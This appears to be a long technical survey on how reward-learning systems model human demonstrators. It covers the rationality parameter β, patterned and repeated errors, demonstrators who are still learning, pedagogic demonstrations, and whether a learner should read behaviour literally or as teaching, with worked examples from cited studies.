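A person whose real β is 1 picks the worse door 27% of the time, and has an 18% chance of picking it at least twice in three tries. When that happens, a learner that assumes β is 5 will favour the wrong hypothesis by at least 148 to 1, while a learner with the right β will usually favour it by only 2.7 to 1. Underestimating β does less harm. A person whose β is 5 nearly always picks the better door, and after three such choices a learner that assumes β is 1 reaches odds of 20 to 1 for the right hypothesis.

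With enough data, both learners find the true reward, because the errors are random. Overestimating β does harm when samples are small, and a main aim of environment design is to make small samples sufficient.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues prove more general versions of this. As the assumed β rises, the learner becomes more confident, and after a mistake the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially. They also state that if the demonstrator is perfect, the true reward function fits best whatever β the learner assumes. That claim is too strong, because their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. With a finite β, a reward function that puts a wider gap between the chosen action and the alternatives fits the same choices better. This objection doesn't undermine their practical advice to err toward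 a low β. In their simulations, a learner that underestimated β chose about equally good policies, although its estimates of the reward parameters were less accurate.

### Estimating β from people

Designers usually just pick a value for β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian IRL methods still require this, and leaves estimating β to future work. Ghosal and colleagues instead give the demonstrator a known reward function, such as a list of points for each colour of tile, and find the β that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour. They fit β separately for each type of feedback, because some types are harder to give than others.

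One study tested a fitted β with seven people on a coloured ten-by-ten grid. Participants gave demonstrations by steering a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if they pressed nothing. They gave comparisons by choosing the better of two finished routes, with no time limit. Using a fitted β instead of 1 improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few errors. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

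The best type of feedback also depends on β. In simulation, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high and less informative when it was low. A very noisy demonstrator with many options will often do something uninformative, while a comparison can be limited to the two options that matter. Larian and colleagues found that a few demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than other feedback did, but they assumed perfect choices. If a designed environment confuses people, asking them to compare two routes through it may be more useful than asking them to demonstrate one.

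Fitting β can also help when the errors are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who cared too much about the most intense moments, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For demonstrators with both of the first two biases, the learner's regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model of the biases. But fitting β did not help with optimism, which the researchers represented as a false belief about the dynamics. Of the biases tested, this is the most like misunderstanding an environment. The best β for an optimistic demonstrator also varied widely with the reward function, so a value fitted to one known reward was a poor guide to another.

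A low fitted β is therefore not evidence that someone acts randomly. Suppose the learner knows that the walkway visitors want coffee and fits β to their first steps. The best fit is zero, which would mean that they choose at random, yet 85% of the visitors take the same first step. To distinguish random errors from systematic ones, the learner has to check whether the errors lean in one direction, which it can do with the same calibration data.

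None of the works discussed here reports β fitted to the same people in both a familiar and an unfamiliar environment. Participants in Ghosal and colleagues' study could practise as much as they liked, and all gave demonstrations before comparisons, so the study does not separate the difficulty of the controls from the effect of experience. These studies therefore do not measure whether unfamiliarity lowers β by some typical amount, though it plausibly does.

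### Letting the errors have a pattern

A learner can give up the assumption that costly mistakes are rare. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe each person as a mixture of an expert and someone who acts at random:

P(a | s) = ρ × (expert's probability of a) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

The expertise level ρ ranges from 0 to 1 and can differ between people and between states. In the hall, someone with a ρ of 0.9 picks the wrong door 5% of the time, no matter how much reward that loses. One wrong choice would then raise the learner's probability for the wrong goal from 50% to 95%, instead of to the 99.99% it reached under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

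The method, ILEED, learns ρ together with the expert's policy from demonstrations labelled only by who gave them. Because it learns a policy, it copies behaviour and does not infer a reward. In one simulation, three demonstrators each knew one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The best of them scored 0.44 on average over the tasks, while the learned policy scored 0.70. This works because each part of the environment was familiar to at least one demonstrator, which may not be true of an environment newly built for the demonstrations.

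Results on human data were more modest. Six people of varying skill operated a robot arm, and ILEED's policies succeeded 66% of the time on average across seven subsets of their demonstrations, compared with 62% for the best method that ignored who gave each demonstration. With the full dataset, both methods succeeded 78% of the time. On chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players in the correct order of skill. But it still treats all error as random, which Beliaev and colleagues list as a limitation.

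Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model consistent bias as well as random error. Each demonstrator i has a precision β_i and acts as if the reward were r + ε_i, the true reward plus a personal distortion. In simulated grids, their method, IRLEED, improved on standard IRL most when the distortions were large and β was high, as expected, since a precise demonstrator repeats a bias reliably. In a simulated version of *Lunar Lander*, each learned policy's score depended on the kind of error. The scores below are relative to the best demonstrator's.

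| Simulated demonstrators | ILEED (noise only) | IRLEED (noise and bias) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, unbiased | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Precise, biased | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Noisy, biased | 0.84 | 1.34 |

The simulated biases were different for each demonstrator and centred on zero, so the demonstrators had only the true reward in common. But the visitors to the walkway share a mistake, as the *Lunar Lander* players seem to have done, and IRLEED could not separate a shared mistake from a shared desire. Beliaev and Pedarsani don't guarantee that it recovers the true reward. They also tested it on recordings of people playing Atari games, but these differed from the simulator in timing and colour, so the improvement there may have little to do with human error.

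If the learner knows which observations to distrust, β can serve as a reliability weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for judgements used to train language models. Another language model estimates how likely each judgement is to reflect a known cognitive bias, and the learner lowers β for that judgement alone. The trained model became less biased even though three-quarters of the simulated judgements favoured the biased answer. Horter and colleagues weight each answer rather than each question, because people who avoid the bias give especially useful answers. This is harder with the walkway, where a step up is a mistake for someone who wants coffee but the right choice for someone who wants the sofa. The learner would have to know what people want before it could tell which steps to discount.

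### Mistakes that people repeat

Suppose someone walks to work by a route that is slightly longer than the best one, four days in a row. The Boltzmann rule predicts the best route on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use this example to argue that people choose whole policies and then keep to them:

P(π) ∝ exp( β J(π) )

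Here J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but given a few observed actions, the model assigns more probability to policies that take them.

Whether a person's repeated choices are independent matters for inferring rewards. Suppose one route is worth 1 more than another under one hypothesis and 1 less under a second, with β at 1. If someone takes the first route on ten days, a learner that treats the days as independent reaches odds of about 22,000 to 1 for the first hypothesis. If the person chose once and then followed a habit, the learner has evidence from only one choice, and the odds should stay at 2.7 to 1.

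Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on other people's play, although it adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes. The Boltzmann model did worse partly because of moments when players did nothing, which made up most of the data. Without these moments its predictions were better, but still worse than those of the other two models.

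The players' goal was known, so this is evidence about predicting people, not about inferring what they want. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the right reward from behaviour. Skalse and Abate's results show that this claim is too strong, because the Boltzmann model can get the frequencies wrong and still lead to the right optimal policies if people take the best actions most often. The new model also still assumes that errors that lose a lot of reward are rare, so it would give a coffee-seeker's choice of the wrong door in the hall nearly as low a probability as the old model would.

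### Demonstrators who improve as they go

Habits can also change, particularly in a new place. Suppose a visitor steps up on the first visit and rides the walkway to the sofa, then steps right on the second. The learner's conclusion depends on how it treats the first visit, even if β is 1 for the second.

| What the learner assumes about the first visit | Belief in coffee after both visits |
|---|---|
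| The visitor already knew about the walkway | 53% |
| The visitor stepped at random | 72% |
| The visitor thought the floor was ordinary | 93% |

Treating the first visit as pure noise is better than treating it as informed, but it discards the most useful clue, that the visitor changed course when they found out where the walkway led.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, tested this with simulated demonstrators who gradually learned the value of each action in a small grid. There were 25 possible reward functions, so the reward learner began with a 4% probability on the true one. When it wrongly assumed that the demonstrator's behaviour was fixed, that probability was barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. The earliest demonstrations misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people try a task before recording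 them. Knowing roughly how the demonstrator learned was often enough to do better. One simulated demonstrator judged each action partly by the rewards that followed it and partly by its estimate of the next state's value. Even when the reward learner was wrong about the balance between the two, it gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%, unless it assumed that the demonstrator relied almost entirely on the rewards.

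A demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more than one who has finished learning. In another of Giles and Chan's examples, two buttons each produce an apple or a banana by chance. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. Someone who doesn't know it will tend to repeat a button that gave them the fruit they like and abandon one that didn't. To infer that preference, the observer has to see the outcomes as well as the choices and know that the person is still learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) applies the same idea to artificial agents, inferring the reward from the changes between successive policies.

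How much an observer can learn this way depends on how the demonstrator learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* first considers someone whose average shortfall in reward per step shrinks to zero. An observer can find the best action in each state by predicting whatever the person last did there, but no algorithm can guarantee good estimates of the reward values. Knowing the best actions is little use in a new environment, where they may differ. If the person instead follows the Boltzmann rule with estimates that approach the true values, an observer can recover the relative values of actions by counting how often the person takes each one.

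The second result holds only if every false belief fades with experience, but the person who distrusts the portal may never lose that distrust. Their behaviour would look settled, so a learner that waited for them to stop improving would treat their choice of the corridor as informed.

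## How people act when they know they are being learned from

People who are only trying to do a task well give literal demonstrations, which can be affected by false beliefs, short plans and random slips. Someone who knows that a learner is watching may instead give a pedagogic demonstration, which is intended partly to show the learner what the reward is.

*Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 paper by Mark Ho and co-authors, illustrates the difference between doing a task and teaching it with a cook preparing a chicken. A cook making dinner works efficiently and avoids contaminating other food. A cook teaching a complete beginner might also make sure the beginner sees them scrub their hands after touching the raw meat, to show that the meat is dangerous.

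### From doing to showing in three steps

Suppose a person can reach the coffee by two equally long routes, one over bare floor and one over a blue rug. The learner has to infer whether stepping on the rug lowers the person's reward by 2 or not at all, and considers both equally likely at first.

*Showing versus Doing* first uses the Boltzmann rule to model how a person would act if they were only doing the task. When β is 1, someone who doesn't mind the rug crosses it half the time, and someone for whom crossing it lowers the reward by 2 does so 12% of the time.

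By Bayes' rule, an observer's belief that the rug is harmless rises to 81% if the person crosses it and falls to 36% if the person keeps to the bare floor.

Finally, the teacher chooses a path according to what the observer would infer from it:

P_showing(path | R) = P_observing(R | path)^α / Σ P_observing(R | path′)^α

The sum runs over all possible paths. The number α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative paths, and the teacher picks at random when α is 0. A teacher who doesn't mind the rug crosses it 69% of the time when α is 1 and 98% when α is 5.

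This formula doesn't weigh what a path costs the teacher against what it conveys. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, therefore give the teacher a combined reward for each move:

reward for showing = reward from the task + κ × (rise in the observer's belief in the truth)

Here κ is how much the person cares about being understood. Suppose the rug route is now a detour that lowers the person's reward by 1. The observer would be 85% sure that the rug is harmless if the person crossed it and 43% sure if the person avoided it, so the detour is worth taking if κ is above about 2.4. In this version, the best move also depends on what the observer already believes. A teacher may therefore act differently on a second visit to the same square, which violates Ramachandran and Amir's assumption of a stationary policy.

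### What people do when they have to show

The 2016 paper tested the model on people in two online experiments. In the first, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. They had to find the reward themselves in a practice block, but after that the researchers told them where it was. The researchers paid the "Do" group for reaching the reward and the "Show" group according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

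The Show group more often chose routes that ruled out the other goals early, even though arriving at a goal already reveals where it is. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, they took such a route in an average of 1.82 rounds out of 3, compared with 1.05 in the Do group. The Show group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, a difference the model had not predicted.

In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous tile took away 2 points. White tiles were always safe. All participants first practised with every combination of safe and dangerous colours. In the main rounds, the researchers told everyone which colours were safe, and also told the Show group that another person would have to learn this by watching them.

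The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth between colours. On average, they returned to an already visited square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group. The variety of coloured tiles they visited, measured by entropy (zero for someone who uses only one colour), was 0.50, compared with 0.39 in the Do group.

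Both groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose them any points. The experiment therefore shows that people will take extra steps to be informative when doing so takes only a little time, but not how much reward they would give up.

### Detours are not noise

A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule treats pacing back and forth between two tiles as erratic behaviour. When the researchers fitted that rule to the Do group, β was 25 for one of the eight combinations of colours and 50 for the rest. In the Show group, β was between 3 and 13 for four of the combinations. A learner that estimates β could therefore rate people as much less reliable even though they were trying to be more informative.

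Greater randomness does not explain the Show group's behaviour well. Even when β was allowed to fall, the Boltzmann rule fitted that group worse than the teaching model did. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison, fitting each participant separately. Adding a teaching motive to the model significantly improved its fit to the Show group (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not to the Do group (p = 0.15).

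The detours also helped observers learn which colours were safe. When other people watched the recorded demonstrations, their odds of judging the colours correctly were 1.5 times as high for the Show group's demonstrations as for the Do group's. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach them raised the odds by a further 14%.

### Showing how the environment works

*Communication in Action* also tested whether people change their behaviour to teach dynamics. Eighty people crossed a grid, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile, and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried a person over the next tile. Strong jumpers did this 75% of the time and weak ones 25%. Everyone practised on 16 grids, and in the main rounds they knew whether their jumpers were strong or weak. The 41 people in the Show group also won or lost 50 points depending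 on whether a partner could tell the jumpers' strength from watching them play.

The Show group made about 0.7 more jumps per round, and the odds that a jump was risky, meaning that it could end on a red tile, were about 2.7 times as high. Repeated jumps give an observer more outcomes to count, but that doesn't explain the extra risks. A person who jumps at a red tile shows that they expect to clear it, even if they land on it. Simulated teachers who assumed that the observer learned only from outcomes jumped more often without taking more risks. Those who assumed that the observer would also consider their intentions took more risks, as people did.

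People who watched the Show group had more than twice the odds of judging the jumpers correctly. The model comparison distinguished the groups less clearly than before, because adding a teaching motive also improved the fit to the Do group, though by much less. The better fit may therefore partly reflect something besides teaching in this task.

These participants gave up points to teach. A learner that knew how the jumpers worked but not the penalty for red tiles could easily misread the avoidable risks they took of landing on red as a sign that they hardly minded red tiles.

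### Better lessons and false rewards

Showing can help even a learner that is not designed to account for teaching. In the 2016 study, researchers gave the tile demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which looks for the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely. The algorithm's estimates were closer to the true rewards when it learned from the Show group than from the Do group. An efficient walk touches few colours, so it reveals little about the others.

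However, the researchers had constrained the algorithm so that only the goal tile could have a positive reward. It therefore could not infer that people paced back and forth over orange tiles because they liked them.

In the rug example, suppose the learner also considers a third possibility, that stepping on the rug is worth 2 to the person, and gives all three equal probability. A person who is indifferent to the rug takes the detour over it to show that it is harmless. A learner that assumes a literal demonstration will then assign 70% probability to the person liking the rug and only 26% to the person being indifferent. Without the third possibility, the same detour would have led the learner to the right answer.

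The nine-square room has the same problem. A person who values the coffee and the window equally normally goes to the coffee because it is closer. If asked to show what they like, they might walk to the window instead. A learner that assumes the person acts efficiently and makes no mistakes will then infer that, if the coffee is worth 10 to them, the window is worth at least 12.3. It has learned that the window matters to the person, but it wrongly concludes that they prefer it to the coffee.

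### Observation, instruction and strangeness

The Show groups had practised, so the environment was no longer strange to them. They also knew that someone would watch them, had instructions to teach, and earned more if their partner learned. We can't tell from the experiments which of these three conditions caused the detours, or whether people would take detours in a strange environment without them.

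People told to teach do not always take detours. In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people played a game in which some objects earned points and others lost them, and only the teacher could see which were which. In one experiment, teachers gave 1,430 demonstrations by replaying a level while their partner watched, and 75% of these achieved the highest possible score. This is plausibly because collecting the good objects already shows which ones are good, whereas an efficient walk across the coloured tiles leaves it mostly unclear which colours are good.

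If that is right, a well-designed environment should produce fewer detours, because it is meant to make efficient behaviour informative. In the hall with two locking doors, the three-step model with α at 1 predicts that a coffee-seeker who understands the doors will choose the right one 99.99% of the time, whether doing or showing. But this assumes that the person knows what the learner is meant to learn. A visitor who thinks it is meant to learn about the carpet might pace up and down on the carpet before choosing a door.

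People who know that someone is watching may also try to look good instead of being informative. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants learned that a member of the research team would review how they used an AI's advice. All participants were paid only for their performance. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the control group switched to the AI's answer 79% of the time. The observed group switched about 7 percentage points less often and performed worse. An observer who took their choices literally would underestimate how useful they found the advice.

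Knowing that a machine will learn from them can change people's choices even when nobody asks them to teach it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told one group that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, but didn't say what or how it would learn. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group. In a second experiment, people also rejected more of these offers when only other people would meet the AI.

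The participants gave up little, since an unfair offer was worth at most 15 cents to them in real money. Even so, a learner that treated their choices as ordinary behaviour would overestimate how much they usually sacrifice for fairness. Measuring their behaviour after the training may not correct this overestimate. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found that people who had trained an AI kept up the changed behaviour in a later session, even after the researchers told them that their responses would no longer train it.

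These people may have been acting on intuition instead of working out what the AI would infer, which the three-step model assumes they do. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers arranged the game so that accepting unfair offers would earn participants more both immediately and later. Participants who were training the AI rejected such offers anyway, which the researchers take as a sign that they were acting on intuition.

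People also act differently depending on how they think the learner works. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Participants who were told that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. Behaviour also differed between people who expected personalised recommendations and people who knew only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about music preferences. The researchers argue that this shows a wish to please the experimenters was not the main cause. In a survey afterwards, some participants said that on real platforms they ignore content they like so that they don't get too much of it, which could lead a learner that took their behaviour literally to infer that they dislike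 it.

None of these studies varied how strange the environment was, so they provide no direct evidence that a strange environment by itself makes people perform for an observer. It might if it looks like a test, because people may then try to guess what the test is for.

Combining teaching with unfamiliarity is a more definite worry, because a teacher can only signal through the dynamics they believe in. Visitors who want coffee and don't know about the moving walkway go up 85% of the time when they are just doing the task. If they are trying to show that they want coffee, with α at 2, the three-step model predicts that 97% of them will go up. A learner that assumes visitors know about the walkway and are just doing the task will then infer even faster that they want the sofa. Each visitor moves its log-odds towards the sofa by 0.75 on average, instead of 0.54.

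## Whether to read a demonstration as teaching

Even if a learner's designer knows that people sometimes teach, the learner still needs a rule for interpreting their demonstrations. A literal learner treats every demonstration as an attempt to do the task well. A teaching-aware learner, which some papers call pragmatic or pedagogic, assumes that the person chose the demonstration because of what a literal learner would infer from it.

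Suppose both routes to the coffee are equally long, and the person in the rug example keeps to the bare floor. A literal learner becomes 64% sure that the person minds the rug. A teaching-aware learner with α at 5 becomes 98% sure, because a teacher who didn't mind the rug would nearly always have crossed it. If the person is teaching, the second learner learns much more from the same walk. But people who are just fetching coffee and don't mind the rug avoid it half the time, and each time they do, the teaching-aware learner will be 98% sure, wrongly, that they mind it.

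### The case for expecting teaching

People have a good reason to teach if the learner will later act on their behalf. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is.

In their example, each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot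 makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

With a literal robot, the person does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). The expert that ordinary IRL assumes would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour. The robot can benefit from this departure without knowing about it. After seeing one of each, a literal robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and a teaching-aware robot infers only that θ is within that range, but both then make 50 of each.

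The same is true of their simulations. In one grid with two areas of high reward, the simulated expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, while the simulated teacher visited both. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after watching the teacher, even though it used ordinary IRL in both cases. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate β. A robot that assumes near-perfect behaviour predicts the same path for many reward functions, so the teacher can't show it which one is right. These results give a reason to want people to teach, but they don't show that a robot should assume people are teaching.

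Some situations do require a teaching-aware learner. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, simulate a human and a robot cooking together. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. When the human waits instead of adding spinach, a literal robot does not work out the recipe, while a teaching-aware robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes similar waiting as purely a signal, because it is a poor move in itself.

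With four possible recipes and β at 5, a teaching human and a teaching-aware robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal pair. With β at 1, the rates were 29% and 24%. The two pairs differ in both the human and the robot, so the comparison doesn't show how much the robot's interpretation contributed. The simulated human also behaved exactly as the robot assumed.

A real person and a robot might not share a convention for what the person's actions mean. Fisac and colleagues point out that pressing a blue button could be a request for a blue object or a red one, and either convention works if both players expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but a strange environment may not have an obvious one.

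Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a literal learner can become impossible to correct. A person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person places the third before the robot places the fourth. The low shape needs both of these blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

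A person who wants the low shape has to place a block at the side. A literal learner expects a person who wants the tall shape to start in either place at random. If its initial belief in the low shape is b, a block at the side raises that belief to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

and no higher, even if the learner assumes a perfectly rational person. With b at 20%, the result is 33%, so the robot still favours the tall shape and puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape. A person who wants the low shape can't get it.

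A teaching-aware learner expects someone who wants the tall shape to start on top, because that removes all doubt and both orders are equally good. It therefore takes a block at the side as proof that the person wants the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning achieves the best possible result when the person can signal every goal unambiguously without doing the task any less well. Their algorithm checks for this condition before relying on it.

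The proof assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational. With b at 20% and the robot setting from the paper's plots, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the low shape to 71% if the person's β is 5. If β is 1, the belief rises only to 31%, which is too low to change what the robot builds.

### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the learner is wrong about whether the person is teaching. Let H₀ be a literal human and R₀ a literal learner. H₁ is a human who teaches R₀, and R₁ is a learner that expects H₁. U(H, R) is the payoff that the human and the learner share, such as the accuracy of the inferred reward. Milli and Dragan prove that

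U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better than R₁ with a human who teaches.
2. H₁ is an improving response to R₀, which means that a literal learner does at least as well with H₁ as with H₀.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better than R₀ with a literal human.

It follows that taking a teacher literally is never worse than taking a literal person for a teacher. In the block game, suppose that 20% of people want the low shape, the learner knows this, and everyone is perfectly rational. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

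| | Literal learner | Teaching-aware learner |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Person just does the task | 80% | 60% |

The literal learner fails everyone who wants the low shape. The teaching-aware learner builds it for them, but when people aren't teaching, it also builds the low shape for half of those who want the tall one.

The ranking guarantees that the literal learner has the better worst case, here 80% instead of 60%, but not that it is better on average. In this game the teaching-aware learner scores 20 points higher than the literal learner with people who teach and 20 points lower with people who don't, so it is the better choice on average if more than half of people teach.

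The theorem assumes little about the human, who can be irrational in many ways as long as their attempts to teach don't leave the literal learner worse off. Even this condition can fail, as it did when the person detoured over the rug to show that it was harmless and a literal learner concluded that they liked it. The theorem assumes more about the learner, which has to respond perfectly to each kind of person and therefore needs an accurate model of both.

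Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a teaching-aware learner responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control even if the learner's model of them is inaccurate. In the block game, anyone can get either shape from it once they know where to put the first block. This argument is good when someone works with the same robot every day, but weaker when a person is giving a first demonstration in an unfamiliar environment, because they don't know how the learner will interpret each move and may never see what it inferred.

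### A test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the coloured-tile demonstrations described earlier. Researchers had recruited 60 people for those demonstrations, some just to do the task and some to teach it as well. The learners initially assigned equal probability to all eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours, and selected the most probable one after each demonstration.

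As the theorem predicts, the teaching-aware learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. But the literal learner also did slightly better than the teaching-aware one with the people who were supposed to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. In simulation, the teaching-aware learner had clearly done better with teachers, so the model of teaching must have been wrong about real teachers in a way that removed this advantage.

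One explanation is that some people in the teaching group just did the task. The teaching model fitted 70.0% of that group better than the literal model did, while the literal model fitted 89.7% of the other group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% of people taught, the teaching-aware learner's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal learner's hardly changed.

They also simulated people who switch between teaching and doing from one move to the next. An even mixture fitted the teaching group best. The teaching-aware learner was right 97% of the time when everyone mixed the two evenly, but only 90% when the simulated people differed from one another as much as the real ones seemed to.

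This can't be the whole explanation, because a teaching-aware learner with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan consider these unknown departures the more compelling reason to prefer a literal learner.

The parameter settings may also have contributed to the literal learner's robustness. Milli and Dragan took theirs from Ho and colleagues' 2018 paper, which had chosen them to make simulated paths look like human ones. In that paper, the literal observer assumed that demonstrators had a β of about 0.33, although the simulated people just doing the task had a β of 12.5. If Milli and Dragan's literal learner used the lower value, it may have been robust partly because its model of the demonstrator allowed for many mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that underestimating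 β is safer than overestimating it.

People who watched the same demonstrations did not show the pattern that Milli and Dragan found. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues found that observers made slightly more accurate judgements when told that the demonstrator was trying to teach them. There was no significant evidence that this benefit depended on whether the demonstrator really was teaching (p = 0.52). Observers who expected teaching were also more confident, by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. The study could have missed a modest harm from misreading literal demonstrations as teaching, but people may also apply the assumption of teaching more flexibly than the teaching-aware learner does.

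### Predicting behaviour and inferring rewards

Milli and Dragan gave the teaching-aware learner a more accurate human model, the mixture of teaching and doing. The mixture predicted the teaching group's moves far better than either pure model, but it did not make the learner's inferences more accurate.

They use a small example to show how this can happen. Put in terms of doors, three people want coffee, and two of them take the left door and one the middle. Six people want the sofa, and two of them take the middle door and four the right. Two human models make these predictions:

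| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-seekers, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sofa-seekers, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Sofa-seekers, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability a model assigns to all nine choices, given what each person wants. It is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ for model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ for model 2, so it is four times as high for model 1.

The inferential likelihood is the probability that the learner gives to what all nine people want after seeing their choices, starting from even odds for each person. Both models identify everyone who took the left or right door, so only the three people at the middle door matter. With model 1, the middle door leaves the odds even, and the likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. With model 2, the middle door means coffee with probability 1/3 and the sofa with probability 2/3. The likelihood is therefore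 (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, so model 2 infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, a slip that would reverse the result.)

Model 1 matches the real frequencies exactly. It does worse than model 2 only because the learner starts from even odds when twice as many people want the sofa, an error that model 2 happens to offset. If the learner started from the right odds, model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 about 0.128. Wrong starting odds can't explain what went wrong with the tiles, because each combination of colours was equally common and the learner assumed that it was.

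But a model can also predict behavior better and infer goals worse when its starting odds are right. Suppose that equal numbers of visitors want the coffee and the sofa, that 90% look around before choosing a door whatever they want, and that 80% then pick the door that leads to it. One model has the right figure for looking around but puts the share who pick the right door at only 55%. Another has the right figure for the doors but puts the share who look around at only half. The first assigns a higher probability to what visitors do given what they want (0.38 against 0.30, as a geometric mean), while the second assigns a higher probability to what they want given what they do (0.61 against 0.53). Similarly, a model of teaching might correctly predict that people will pace about on the tiles and still be wrong about what their pacing reveals.

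Milli and Dragan suggest fitting human models to the inferential likelihood directly. This is harder to compute, because changing the model's predictions for one reward function also affects what the learner infers about the others.

### A learner that stays unsure

A learner can also infer the reward and whether the person is teaching at the same time. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that does this and gave it the real tile demonstrations. Its final belief in the true combination of colours was 0.23 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when people were teaching than when they were just doing the task. Its belief that the person was trying to be informative was only 0.09 higher, so it could tell the two groups apart, but not well. Because Ho and colleagues compared groups of demonstrators, their result doesn't show whether an unsure observer is more accurate than a literal one.

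In principle, a learner that knows how many people teach, and how they do it, can't do worse on average than a literal learner, because it can always act like one. In the block game with b at 20%, this learner should treat a block at the side as a sign of the low shape only if more than half of people teach. But a learner that believes 70% of people teach when only 20% do will build the right shape 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a literal learner.

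Watching the same person for longer would help. Someone who wants the tall shape and starts on top ten times in a row is unlikely to be choosing at random, though this may be habit rather than teaching. Milli and Dragan's mixture-model learner also allowed for both kinds of behaviour, but this didn't improve its inferences.

In an unfamiliar environment, the person may also be confused. Someone who keeps doubling back because they are lost can look like someone pacing between tiles to teach. A learner that assumes the person is either doing the task or teaching it may mistake the confusion for teaching.

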